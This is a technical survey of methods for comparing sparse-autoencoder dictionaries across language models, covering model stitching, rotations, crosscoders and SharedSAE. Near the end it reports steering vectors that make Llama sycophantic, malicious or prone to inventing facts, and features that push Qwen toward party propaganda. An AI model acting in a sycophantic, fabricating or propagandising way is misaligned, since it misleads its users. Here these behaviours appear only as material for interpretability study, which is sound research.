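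For models within a family, latents that fire on the same words have decoder directions that line up better than chance, especially in the middle layers, but the full pattern of distances agrees only weakly. Neither score uses the encoder weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in models trained from different seeds, decoder directions can agree while the encoders differ so much that one model's dictionary fails completely on the other's activations.

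## Moving a dictionary from one model to another with a linear map

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries differ even when researchers retrain them on the same model, so comparing dictionaries from two models cannot cleanly isolate differences between the models. Researchers can avoid needing a second dictionary by mapping the first model's dictionary into the second model's activation space and testing whether it still works there. If a linear map is enough, this is evidence that the features are arranged similarly in both spaces. A more flexible map would be weaker evidence, because the map itself could compute features that the second model does not represent.

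### Two stitches

Model stitching began with image-recognition networks. Researchers run the first layers of one network, pass the result through a small learned map called the stitch, and feed the stitch's output into the later layers of another network. If the second network's final output is good, it can use what the first has computed.

Good output from a stitched network does not prove that the two networks it joins represent things alike. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitched image networks could reach high accuracy even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did. They suspect that the stitches produced representations that differed from the ones the receiving layer normally gets but led to similar results. As a remedy, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends fitting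 the stitch to the receiving network's own activations instead of its final output. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that similarity requires good stitches in both directions. If a large model represented everything a small one does and much more, a stitch from large to small could be perfect while one from small to large was poor.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, met both conditions. They took a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family and ran the same text through both. For each token, this gives an activation $h_A$ with $d_A$ entries and an activation $h_B$ with $d_B$ entries. One stitch maps up and the other maps down:

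$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow .$$

The researchers trained both maps together, with the following loss on each token:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\,h_B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\,h_A\big)\\ &+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\,h_A\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\,h_B\big).\end{aligned}$$

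MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors. The first two terms measure each map's error in predicting the other model's activation. The last two measure how far the maps are from undoing each other, and the researchers gave them the same weight as the first two ($\alpha = 1$). They picked a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the larger model's layer that had the highest SVCCA score with it, so the results are for well-matched layers.

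### How well the stitched models predict text

The table gives the next-token loss of each model alone and of the stitched combinations. In the last column, B's activations go down into A's space and back up before B's remaining layers run.

| A and B | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | B to A and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
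| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

A uniform guess over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the stitches carry over most of what the receiving model needs. But Gemma-2-9B's loss still rises by 0.92, from 2.36 on its own to 3.28 when it continues from Gemma-2-2B's activations. The stitched model therefore typically gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that Gemma-2-9B gives it ($e^{-0.92} \approx 0.40$).

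Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. This fits GPT-2, where the stitched model does almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small. In the other two families, stitching from the small model to the large one gives a worse result than the small model alone (3.99 against 3.60 for Pythia, 3.28 against 2.52 for Gemma), so the stitch itself must also make the result worse.

The missing dimensions account for only part of this. When Gemma-2-9B's activations pass through the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions and return, the loss rises by 0.30, about a third of the 0.92. The rest presumably arises because a linear map cannot predict the larger model's activations well enough from the smaller model's. The small rise in loss from the round trip is weak evidence of similarity in any case. Because the maps are trained to undo each other, they may preserve information about B in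 directions that A hardly uses.

### Transferring the dictionary

The two stitches make it possible to use A's dictionary on B. One stitch maps B's activation down into A's space, the dictionary reconstructs it there, and the other stitch maps the reconstruction back up into B's space. Because the stitches are linear apart from their offsets, these three steps can be combined into a single new dictionary for B.

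Write A's dictionary as $\hat{h}_A = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h_A + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU, TopK or another such nonlinearity and $b_{\text{enc}}$ includes any offset that the encoder subtracts first. Substituting the downward map for $h_A$ and applying the upward map to the result gives

$$\begin{aligned}\hat{h}_B &= P_\uparrow\Big[W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) + b_{\text{dec}}\Big] + b_\uparrow\\ &= \underbrace{P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}}_{W'_{\text{dec}}}\,\sigma\big(\underbrace{W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow}_{W'_{\text{enc}}}\,h_B + \underbrace{W_{\text{enc}}b_\downarrow + b_{\text{enc}}}_{b'_{\text{enc}}}\big) + \underbrace{P_\uparrow b_{\text{dec}} + b_\uparrow}_{b'_{\text{dec}}}.\end{aligned}$$

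The downward map changes what each latent responds to, and the upward map changes what it adds to the reconstruction. Each latent in the new dictionary comes from the latent with the same index in the old one, so there is no need to search for matching latents.

The next table compares each original dictionary on A with its transferred version on B, which had no further training. "Added loss" is the increase in the model's next-token loss when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the real activations.

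| A and B | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Gemma's dictionary transfers best. Its unexplained variance doubles, but its added loss rises by much less than in the other pairs, and about as many latents fire per token as before (74.7 against 77.2). The latent count is informative because Gemma's dictionaries use JumpReLU, which lets the number of active latents vary, whereas the Pythia and GPT-2 dictionaries use TopK, which fixes it.

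The NeurIPS version of the paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, describes the representation spaces of small and large models as highly similar. This seems too strong for Pythia, where the transferred dictionary leaves half the variance unexplained. But the transferred dictionary does better than a random one, which supports the weaker claim that the spaces have a good deal in common.

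### The rank limit

A dictionary transferred from a smaller model cannot span the larger model's activation space. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160m's have 768. Every transferred decoder direction is $P_\uparrow$ times a vector of 512 numbers, so all 32,768 directions lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions, and adding more latents would not enlarge it. The reconstruction therefore never varies along at least 256 dimensions. The encoder has the same limit, because at least 256 dimensions of Pythia-160m's activations have no influence on $P_\downarrow h_B$. A feature that exists only in those dimensions cannot activate any latent.

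Chen and colleagues offer this limit as a partial explanation for the poor reconstruction, and a rough bound suggests that it is only partial. The best 512-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space always contains at least two thirds of the variance, so with an ideal choice of subspace the limit loses at most 33%. Adding the 17% that the original dictionary missed gives 50%, slightly less than the 52% observed. For GPT-2, the same sum is 36% (25% plus 11%), and 39% was observed. The true loss from the limit is probably well below these bounds, because activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. For Gemma, the bound is too loose to be useful, since the sum is 57% (36% plus 21%) and only 42% was observed.

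### A head start for training

The transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues continued training it on Pythia-160m, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than a dictionary that started from random weights. Its decoder directions also turned less during training, which suggests that many of them were already close to useful directions.

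The saving depends on already having a dictionary for the small model. By the researchers' estimates, a full training run takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations for the Pythia-70m dictionary and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for the Pythia-160m one. The stitch adds $1.4 \times 10^{15}$. Halving the larger run would save $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which is fewer than it takes to train the smaller dictionary. The method therefore saves computation for someone who wants both dictionaries, but not for someone who would have to train the smaller one just to get the larger one. For small dictionaries, the stitch itself can take more computation than it saves.

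Faster training is also indirect evidence about individual features. Random weights carry no information about B's activations, whereas the stitch is fitted to the directions in which they vary, and part of the speedup could come from that alone. A control that starts from random directions matching the overall spread of B's activations would separate this effect from any benefit of the transferred features.

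### Which latents transfer

Chen and colleagues compared each original latent with its transferred version to find out which latents keep their role. They used attribution similarity, Bricken and colleagues' measure of how similarly two latents affect the next-token prediction. This measure is less reliable in models with more than one layer.

The researchers first classified the latents as structural or semantic. They had a language model write five variants of each sentence, with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content words. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent that fires on the last comma of a list fires on both sentences, so it counts as structural, while a latent for food fires on only the first and counts as semantic.

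Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic latents were at the top of the range and many at the bottom. This pattern was clearest in GPT-2 and similar in the other two families. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while the more structural core of the language stays much the same.

Frequency could explain part of the difference. Structural latents tend to fire more often, so they account for more of the variance that the stitch is trained to preserve. A rare semantic latent may transfer badly because fitting its direction does little to reduce the stitch's training loss, even if the larger model has the same feature. The classification is also noisy. The variants keep words such as "but", so a latent for that one word counts as structural.

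The researchers also examined a few latents with known functions, including two entropy features in GPT-2 small. These affect how confident a prediction is more than which token is most likely. They add large vectors in directions that barely affect the logits directly. Both kept these properties after the transfer to GPT-2 medium.

A third latent is an attention-deactivation feature, which pushes a later attention head towards being inactive on a token. An inactive head typically puts its attention on the marker at the start of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the researchers again found a head on which the transferred latent has this effect. The test is lenient because GPT-2 medium has more than 200 heads after the stitched layer and only one needs to show the effect. The same latent had the opposite effect on another head, and the researchers could not explain why.

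### Probes and steering vectors

The transfer formula also applies to single directions. A probe is a vector $w$ whose dot product with an activation indicates whether some property is present, much like a row of the encoder. Since $w^\top P_\downarrow h_B = (P_\downarrow^\top w)^\top h_B$, multiplying a probe for A by $P_\downarrow^\top$ gives a probe for B. A steering vector is like a decoder direction, so multiplying it by $P_\uparrow$ transfers it from A to B.

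Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m and tested them on eight classification tasks. Probes that read the whole activation vector did about as well after transfer as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that read only a few latents beat random latents on most tasks but failed on the programming-language and human-language tasks until the researchers retrained them on the transferred latents.

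Steering was less consistent. The researchers used vectors from Gemma-2-2B to make Gemma-2-9B answer English prompts in 20 other languages. On average, the transferred vectors worked on about 22% of prompts, compared with about 32% for Gemma-2-9B's own vectors. The transferred German vector worked nearly as well as the model's own (83% against 85%), but the Greek one rarely worked (4% against 87%). The French one did better than the model's own (69% against 9%), so a poor native vector can make transfer look better than it is. Languages that are common in web text tended to transfer better.

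All of these pairs come from within a family. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applied the same two rules across families, to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. The directions represented truthfulness and positive sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes, and transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of its own vectors. The steering vectors did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. If the same holds for latents, a transferred dictionary may detect features better than it reproduces their effects. However, two broad concepts are too few to establish this, and the probe scores are close to their maximum, which makes the probes' losses look smaller.

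### Why a rotation is a stricter test

A general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, while a rotation preserves every length and angle. A rotation therefore fits well only if the two sets of activations have nearly the same shape. In the SVCCA example, a linear map turns one rectangle of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" exactly into the other, but the best rotation, after centring both, explains only 20% of the variance.

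There is also a theoretical reason to prefer rotations. Elhage and colleagues' example of word embeddings allowed any invertible matrix as a change of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that current transformers allow fewer changes, because each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. In the simplest version, the layer receives $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$. If $Mh$ replaces $h$, the following weights can undo the matrix $M$ but not a change in relative lengths. The model therefore behaves the same only if $\lVert Mh\rVert$ is a fixed multiple of $\lVert h\rVert$ for every $h$, so $M$ must be a rotation (or reflection) times a constant. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) likewise uses a single such matrix for the whole residual stream when it aligns two transformers. If two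 models differ only in their arbitrary choice of coordinates, a rotation should be enough, and any stretching that a general map needs reflects a real difference.

Normalisation limits the freedom within one model, though, and does not explain why two independently trained models should differ by a rotation. Murphy and Brostow tested this with vectors for words. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer 300 others. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the rotation achieved 92% of what the best linear map did, measured by the effects on other words. Rescaling the axes as well closed most of the remaining gap. For transferred steering directions, *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that rotations did better than linear regression but 5.6 points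 worse than native steering. These results concern directions for words and concepts, so they do not show whether the latents of a dictionary also agree up to a rotation.

### Rotating one seed's dictionary onto another's

Jordan McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* studied nine versions of Pythia-70m with different random seeds. McCann trained a dictionary on one version and applied it to the activations of the others. Average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative at most of them. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than predicting the average activation.

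McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of models. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two models' activations on token $t$, with their averages subtracted, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \sum_t \lVert R\,y_t - x_t\rVert^2 .$$

The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_t x_t y_t^\top$. With the activations rotated this way, the same dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99. The paper concludes that dictionaries are universal up to a rotation.

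The rotations look random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for uniformly random rotations in 512 dimensions. A random-looking $R$ would be expected if each training run ends up with its own arbitrary coordinates, but also if the two models had nothing in common, so the match is not evidence for or against shared features.

### Good reconstruction without matching latents

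Explained variance does not measure whether individual latents match the other model's features. Suppose a dictionary has two latents, with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The other model's rotated activations contain two features that occur one at a time, in the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dictionary reconstructs both perfectly, the first as 0.8 of one latent plus 0.6 of the other. Explained variance is 1, but each feature activates both latents, so neither latent corresponds to either feature.

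The score also compares the reconstruction with the rotated activation, not with the first model's activation on the same token, so a rotated activation can score well by falling anywhere in the region that the dictionary covers. In McCann's baseline, on a much smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, while rotated activations from other seeds scored 0.976 to 0.990. This noise contains no features, so nearly all of the score comes from the overall spread of the activations.

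Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same weakness in dictionaries that had not been moved between models. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones.

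McCann compared latents individually by running the same dictionary on two versions of Pythia-70m and correlating each latent's firing strengths on one with its firing strengths on the other. The rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 at every layer to between 0.25 and 0.44, with 15–51% of latents exceeding 0.5. These figures are lower than the 0.725 found for a reseeded Pythia-160M by Wang and colleagues, who matched each latent to its best partner among hundreds of thousands, whereas McCann compared each latent only with itself. Even with the rotation, many latents still respond to different tokens in the two models.

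The dictionaries may be part of the cause. Before any rotation, McCann found that decoder directions from different seeds matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. Shared features cannot explain this if the models differ by a random rotation $R$. A latent with direction $d$ in one model would then have direction $Rd$ in the other. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between the two would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, and even the best accidental match among 4,096 latents would reach only about 0.18. The high cosines could arise if all the dictionaries started from the same random weights and moved little during training. This is plausible because McCann trained them on about 65,000 tokens, and Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stayed near their starting values even after 500 million tokens.

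If so, the latents are close to random directions, and their modest correlations are weak evidence about whether interpretable features recur. In the blog post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) proposes testing models with more than 10 billion parameters and would give up the rotation account if rotated activations did not score higher than unrotated ones. This test is easy to pass when the unrotated score is negative. A more demanding test would use fully trained dictionaries with independent starting weights and check whether each latent, once rotated, closely matches a latent in the other model's own dictionary.

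## Training one dictionary on several models

A dictionary moved from one model to another can contain only features learned from the first model. Researchers can instead train a single dictionary on several models, so that each latent number refers to the same unit in all of them. This removes the matching step and the disagreement between separately trained dictionaries. But training now pushes the models' latents to agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the models are alike.

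### The crosscoder

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It reads the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of two models on the same text and computes a single list of firing strengths $f_1, \dots, f_n$ from both. Each latent has two decoder directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, and the same strengths rebuild both activations:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B .$$

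The two directions can have different numbers of entries, so the models may differ in width. In the notation used here, the loss given by Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A\rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big).$$

The last term penalizes firing, as in an ordinary dictionary. It includes the lengths of the decoder directions because the crosscoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

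Since both models use the same firing strengths, activation correlation is 1 by construction and carries no information. What can differ is how much a latent adds to each reconstruction. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measure this with the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

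A value near 1 means the latent matters only to model A, a value near 0 means it matters only to model B, and 0.5 means it matters equally to both.

A value near 0.5 does not prove that both models have the feature. Suppose a latent fires because model A has a clear direction for Arabic script. Model B's activations on Arabic text will also differ from its activations on other text, even if B has no single direction for the script. B's decoder will learn the average difference, so the latent will look shared.

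The loss also favours shared latents. Suppose each of two models has a feature whose omission adds 1 to its squared error, and the two features fire on the same tokens. One latent with a direction in each model removes 2 from the total error, while a latent exclusive to one model removes only 1. This advantage comes from the limited size of the dictionary and, in TopK versions, from the limited number of latents that may fire. It does not come from the sparsity penalty, which is twice as large for the shared latent. The version that Chaudhari and colleagues use ranks latents by their strength times the sum of their two decoder lengths. A latent of length 1 in both models therefore ranks above an exclusive latent of length 1 that fires almost twice as strongly.

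Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the effect in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. All three types of crosscoder they tested learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

### Aligning text across tokenizers

Training a joint dictionary requires activations from all its models for the same piece of text. This is difficult when one model receives "1989" as a single token and another receives "198" and "9". The problem had limited Lan and colleagues to comparing models within the same family. Jiralerspong and Bricken solved it with a matching procedure and made the first crosscoder comparison of models with different architectures.

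The procedure moves through both token sequences in parallel. If the next two tokens have the same text, it pairs them. If not, it extends whichever stretch of text is shorter until the two match. In the example, it compares "1989" with "198", adds the "9", and finds a match. It then keeps only the activation at the last token of each stretch, which can include information that attention has gathered from the earlier tokens. In a test on 1,000 texts, the procedure aligned 99.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Most failures were chats with unusual symbols, quotation marks or emoji.

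Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to any number of models. Across four tokenizers, 93% of their 4 million stretches of text were a single token in every model. Only nine of about 11,500 passages failed to align completely, seven because of Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text and two because of long strings of digits. Alignment therefore loses very little English text, but these figures are weak evidence about languages that tokenizers split less consistently.

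### SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues trained their shared dictionary, SharedSAE, on base models from four developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They took activations from about 85% of the way through each model, at 3.9 million aligned positions in educational web text.

Unlike a crosscoder, SharedSAE gives each model its own firing strengths. Model $m$'s encoder turns its activation into a list $a_m$ of 32,768 strengths. The strengths then act as votes on which 128 latents to keep for all four models:

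$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\Big).$$

Dividing each list by its length gives the models equal weight, even though the typical lengths of their activations differ by a factor of about 1,000. When the researchers added up the raw strengths instead, Gemma supplied 93% of the total.

The loss has two main parts. The first is the error in rebuilding each model's activation from that model's own strengths. The second is the cross-reconstruction error, which is measured by rescaling one model's strengths to the other's overall level and passing them through the other's decoder. Cross-reconstruction gives each latent a similar role in every model, since a strength computed from Llama has to help rebuild Gemma's activation.

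In half of the training steps, the strengths from one randomly chosen model determine which 128 latents are used for all four models. This solo selection prepares the dictionary for ordinary use, where only one model runs. With Gemma running alone, the explained variance was 0.155 in an early version trained without solo selection and 0.727 with it.

With solo selection, SharedSAE reconstructs almost as well as separate dictionaries of the same size, explaining 0.803 of the variance on average compared with 0.831. It has as many parameters as the four separate dictionaries combined, because each model keeps its own encoder and decoder, but it requires less labelling because one description of a latent can serve all four models.

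Cross-reconstruction explains 0.749 of the variance on average. An earlier version explained 0.726, compared with 0.610 for a linear map fitted directly between the models' activations. But SharedSAE has two advantages over the linear map, because the receiving model's feature strengths count towards the joint selection and the size of its code on each token sets the scale.

In a stricter test, the sending model alone selected the features, and each pair of models had a fixed scale. The researchers then replaced the receiving model's activations with the reconstruction. Next-token prediction scored 0.94 on average, where 0 is the score with the average activation and 1 is the score with the real activation. Reconstructions that used the receiving model's own feature strengths scored 0.95–0.97. However, the divergence from the original model's predicted probabilities roughly doubled, so the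 substitute still changes the predictions noticeably.

### Two methods from vision research

Researchers had already built shared dictionaries for image models. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents, called a USAE, on three vision models with different training tasks (DINOv2, SigLIP and an image classifier). At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations, and used that code to reconstruct the activations of all three. A code explained 59–77% of the variance in the activations of the model it came from and 25–45% in those of the others. So some information carried over between models, but far less than in SharedSAE's four language models, which were all trained to predict text.

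SPARC, a method for vision and multimodal models, is closer to SharedSAE. It has separate encoders and decoders, a joint TopK selection, and cross-reconstruction. But it discards the size of the activations, does not balance each model's influence on the selection, and never trains with a selection based on one model alone.

Ognev and colleagues trained both methods on their four language models. Each correlation in the table measures how closely a latent's firing strengths agree between two models, and is the median over latents.

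| Dictionary | Explained variance, solo selection | Cross-reconstruction | Correlation, joint selection | Correlation, solo selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.831 | – | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.640 | – | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

SPARC has the highest correlation under joint selection and the lowest under solo selection. Joint selection makes a latent available to all four models on the same tokens, which produces correlation even if the models would not have selected it separately.

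The zero for SPARC is also misleading, but it understates how much the models agree. On a typical token, all four models select 49 of the same 128 latents. But Gemma uses only 7,719 latents overall, while OLMo uses 31,097. Pairs that include Gemma are compared on a small core of common latents, where the correlation is 0.74–0.77. The other pairs include thousands of rare latents that do not agree, and these pull the overall median down to zero. The comparison also favours SharedSAE because its correlations come from a dictionary trained for more than 50 passes through the data, compared with 8 for SPARC and 32 for USAE.

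### How much of the agreement comes from training

Under solo selection, SharedSAE's correlation is 0.785, which is 1.8 times the 0.428 of separate dictionaries matched afterwards. Part of SharedSAE's score must come from joint training rather than from similarity between the models, because two dictionaries trained on Qwen3 with different seeds matched at only 0.77, and Qwen3 cannot resemble Llama more than it resembles itself.

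Removing the cross-reconstruction loss from an earlier version of SharedSAE lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 but hardly changed how well the dictionary reconstructed each model's activations. Even without that loss, training favored correlated latents, because latents were selected jointly across the models.

Training can make the latents agree only if each model already encodes the relevant information in a nearly linear form. This is because the language models stay fixed, and each encoder is only a linear map plus an offset, with negative outputs set to zero. The latents must also explain most of the variance in every model, which rules out a dictionary of trivial properties that all four encode.

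But the retraining experiments showed that a model has more than one good dictionary, so joint training can pick, for each model, one that matches the other models' dictionaries. SharedSAE is therefore good evidence that a common dictionary exists for these four models, but much weaker evidence that the common latents are each model's natural units.

In solo selection, each model selects its own 128 latents, which removes the most obvious source of circularity. On average, all four models have 59 selected latents in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Those 59 alone explain 0.725 of the variance. The result also holds on Wikipedia text that SharedSAE had not seen in training, where the median correlation is 0.72. However, the encoders' training included solo selection, and the loss was lower when they produced strengths that other models could use.

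Ognev and colleagues never optimised the descriptions of latents, so the descriptions provide another check. They generated descriptions for 100 latents and scored how clearly each identified the text on which its latent fired. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 on one or more models averaged 0.85 over all four, but only about 17% of the cases passed that filter. In a separate test, they described each of 90 latents four times, once from each model's strongest examples, without looking at the other models' descriptions. The four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the 90 latents.

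These results depend on training more than they seem to. A latent's description depends on the passages where it fires, and training had pushed each latent to fire on the same passages across models. The researchers had also selected most of the 90 latents partly for their high correlation between models.

A latent's effect on a model's output is a better test, because the loss does not measure it. When Ognev and colleagues added a latent's decoder direction to each model's activations, the 30 tokens it promoted most had an overlap of 0.19 between models, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, one latent for geological strata promoted English terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Steering with 12 selected latents moved all four models towards the same concepts, but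 latents that detect particular words, such as the names of months, had no such effect. A latent's effects are therefore similar across models, but less similar than the inputs on which it fires.

### Attaching models that the dictionary never saw

Testing on held-out models addresses another part of the objection, since the latents cannot have been chosen to suit them. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of the four models, froze it, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. They repeated this with each model held out in turn. On average, the held-out models reached 97.9% of the explained variance that their own separate dictionaries achieved, and their latents correlated with those of the original models at 0.785, the same as in joint training.

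The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a fifth developer. It explained 97% as much variance as Qwen's own dictionary and 101% as much as Hunyuan's.

The new encoder still learns from the latents that the original models select, and for a model of width 2,048 the new encoder and decoder have about 134 million weights. Success therefore shows that the new model's activations contain the information in those latents and can be rebuilt from them, but a dictionary trained on the new model alone might not contain the same latents.

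In one comparison, the researchers fitted a linear map to predict Qwen3's activations from Gemma's, without training on the latents. They then passed the mapped activations through Qwen3's existing encoder, from a dictionary that had never included Gemma. The resulting latents correlated with those of Llama and OLMo at 0.72, close to the trained encoder's 0.785. Reconstruction was much worse, with 69% of a separate dictionary's explained variance, compared with 98% for the trained encoder. A simple map therefore preserves when latents fire better than it preserves the activations themselves.

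### Aligning the models before training the dictionary

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (August 2026) reversed the order of the two steps. They first mapped the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B into a common 3,072-dimensional space, then trained a sparse dictionary on that space. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all the models share two small nonlinear networks. The adapters are trained to rebuild each model's activations from those of any other model, and to place activations for the same text closer together than activations for different texts.

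The dictionary has 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' active latents by Jaccard similarity. It was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, which means that two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. The researchers then attached OLMo-2-7B, which the dictionary had not been trained on, and its overlap with the four original models was 0.60 to 0.61.

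The OLMo result is less independent than it appears, because OLMo's adapter was trained to map each text to the average of its positions for the other four models. Any dictionary will give similar latents to two activations that are mapped to nearly the same point. The overlap therefore mainly measures how well OLMo's activations can be aligned with the others, and only indirectly whether OLMo has the same features. The shared nonlinear networks also make the mapping more flexible than a linear stitch.

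The common dictionary loses more information than separate ones. Replacing activations with its reconstructions raised next-token loss by 0.19–0.40, compared with 0.06–0.13 for dictionaries trained on one model each.

The models had also passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues used a linear map to predict Llama's activations from those of each candidate, then checked whether the prediction identified the right text among 4,096. Four of nine candidates passed, with scores above 98%. The other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, scored below 5%. The overlap of 0.6 therefore applies only to models already known to align well. Models that fail the test may still share features, since Gemma-3-1B, a smaller relative of one rejected model, fits into SharedSAE with little loss.

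### Searching for features that only one model has

Ognev and colleagues also looked for latents used by only one model. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to belong to one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did. Most of the others were either too rare to classify or used by several models. Of all the latents that looked specific in the larger sample, they examined 66 that showed little or no correlation between models. They checked the encoders' raw responses, without TopK selection, and found 24 latents (0.07% of the dictionary) that responded in only one model. Of these, 21 responded only in Gemma.

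We would expect such a small number from a method that rewards sharing, so it probably understates the differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder has the opposite tendency. It reserves 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model and leaves 90% shared. Each reserved latent reads and reconstructs only one model's activations, so it does not need to be useful to both models.

The first crosscoder was trained on 100 million aligned activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using equal parts web text and chat. A second compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the dedicated version explained the same fraction of variance as a standard crosscoder (0.817).

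Before looking for differences, the researchers tested whether the shared latents had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. They took steering vectors that make Llama sycophantic, malicious or prone to inventing facts, and found the ten shared latents closest to each vector. They then combined the same latents' directions in Qwen, which produced similar behaviour. This is useful evidence because the crosscoder had not been trained on the vectors or the behaviour, but it rests on example responses rather than a count of successes.

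To find the differences that mattered, Claude Opus 4.1 described the reserved latents and flagged those that might relate to safety or ideology. Jiralerspong and Bricken then steered the models with promising candidates. Their clearest examples are these:

| Model | Feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strengthening it produces propaganda; suppressing it produces a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square |
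| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strengthening it produces claims of American superiority |
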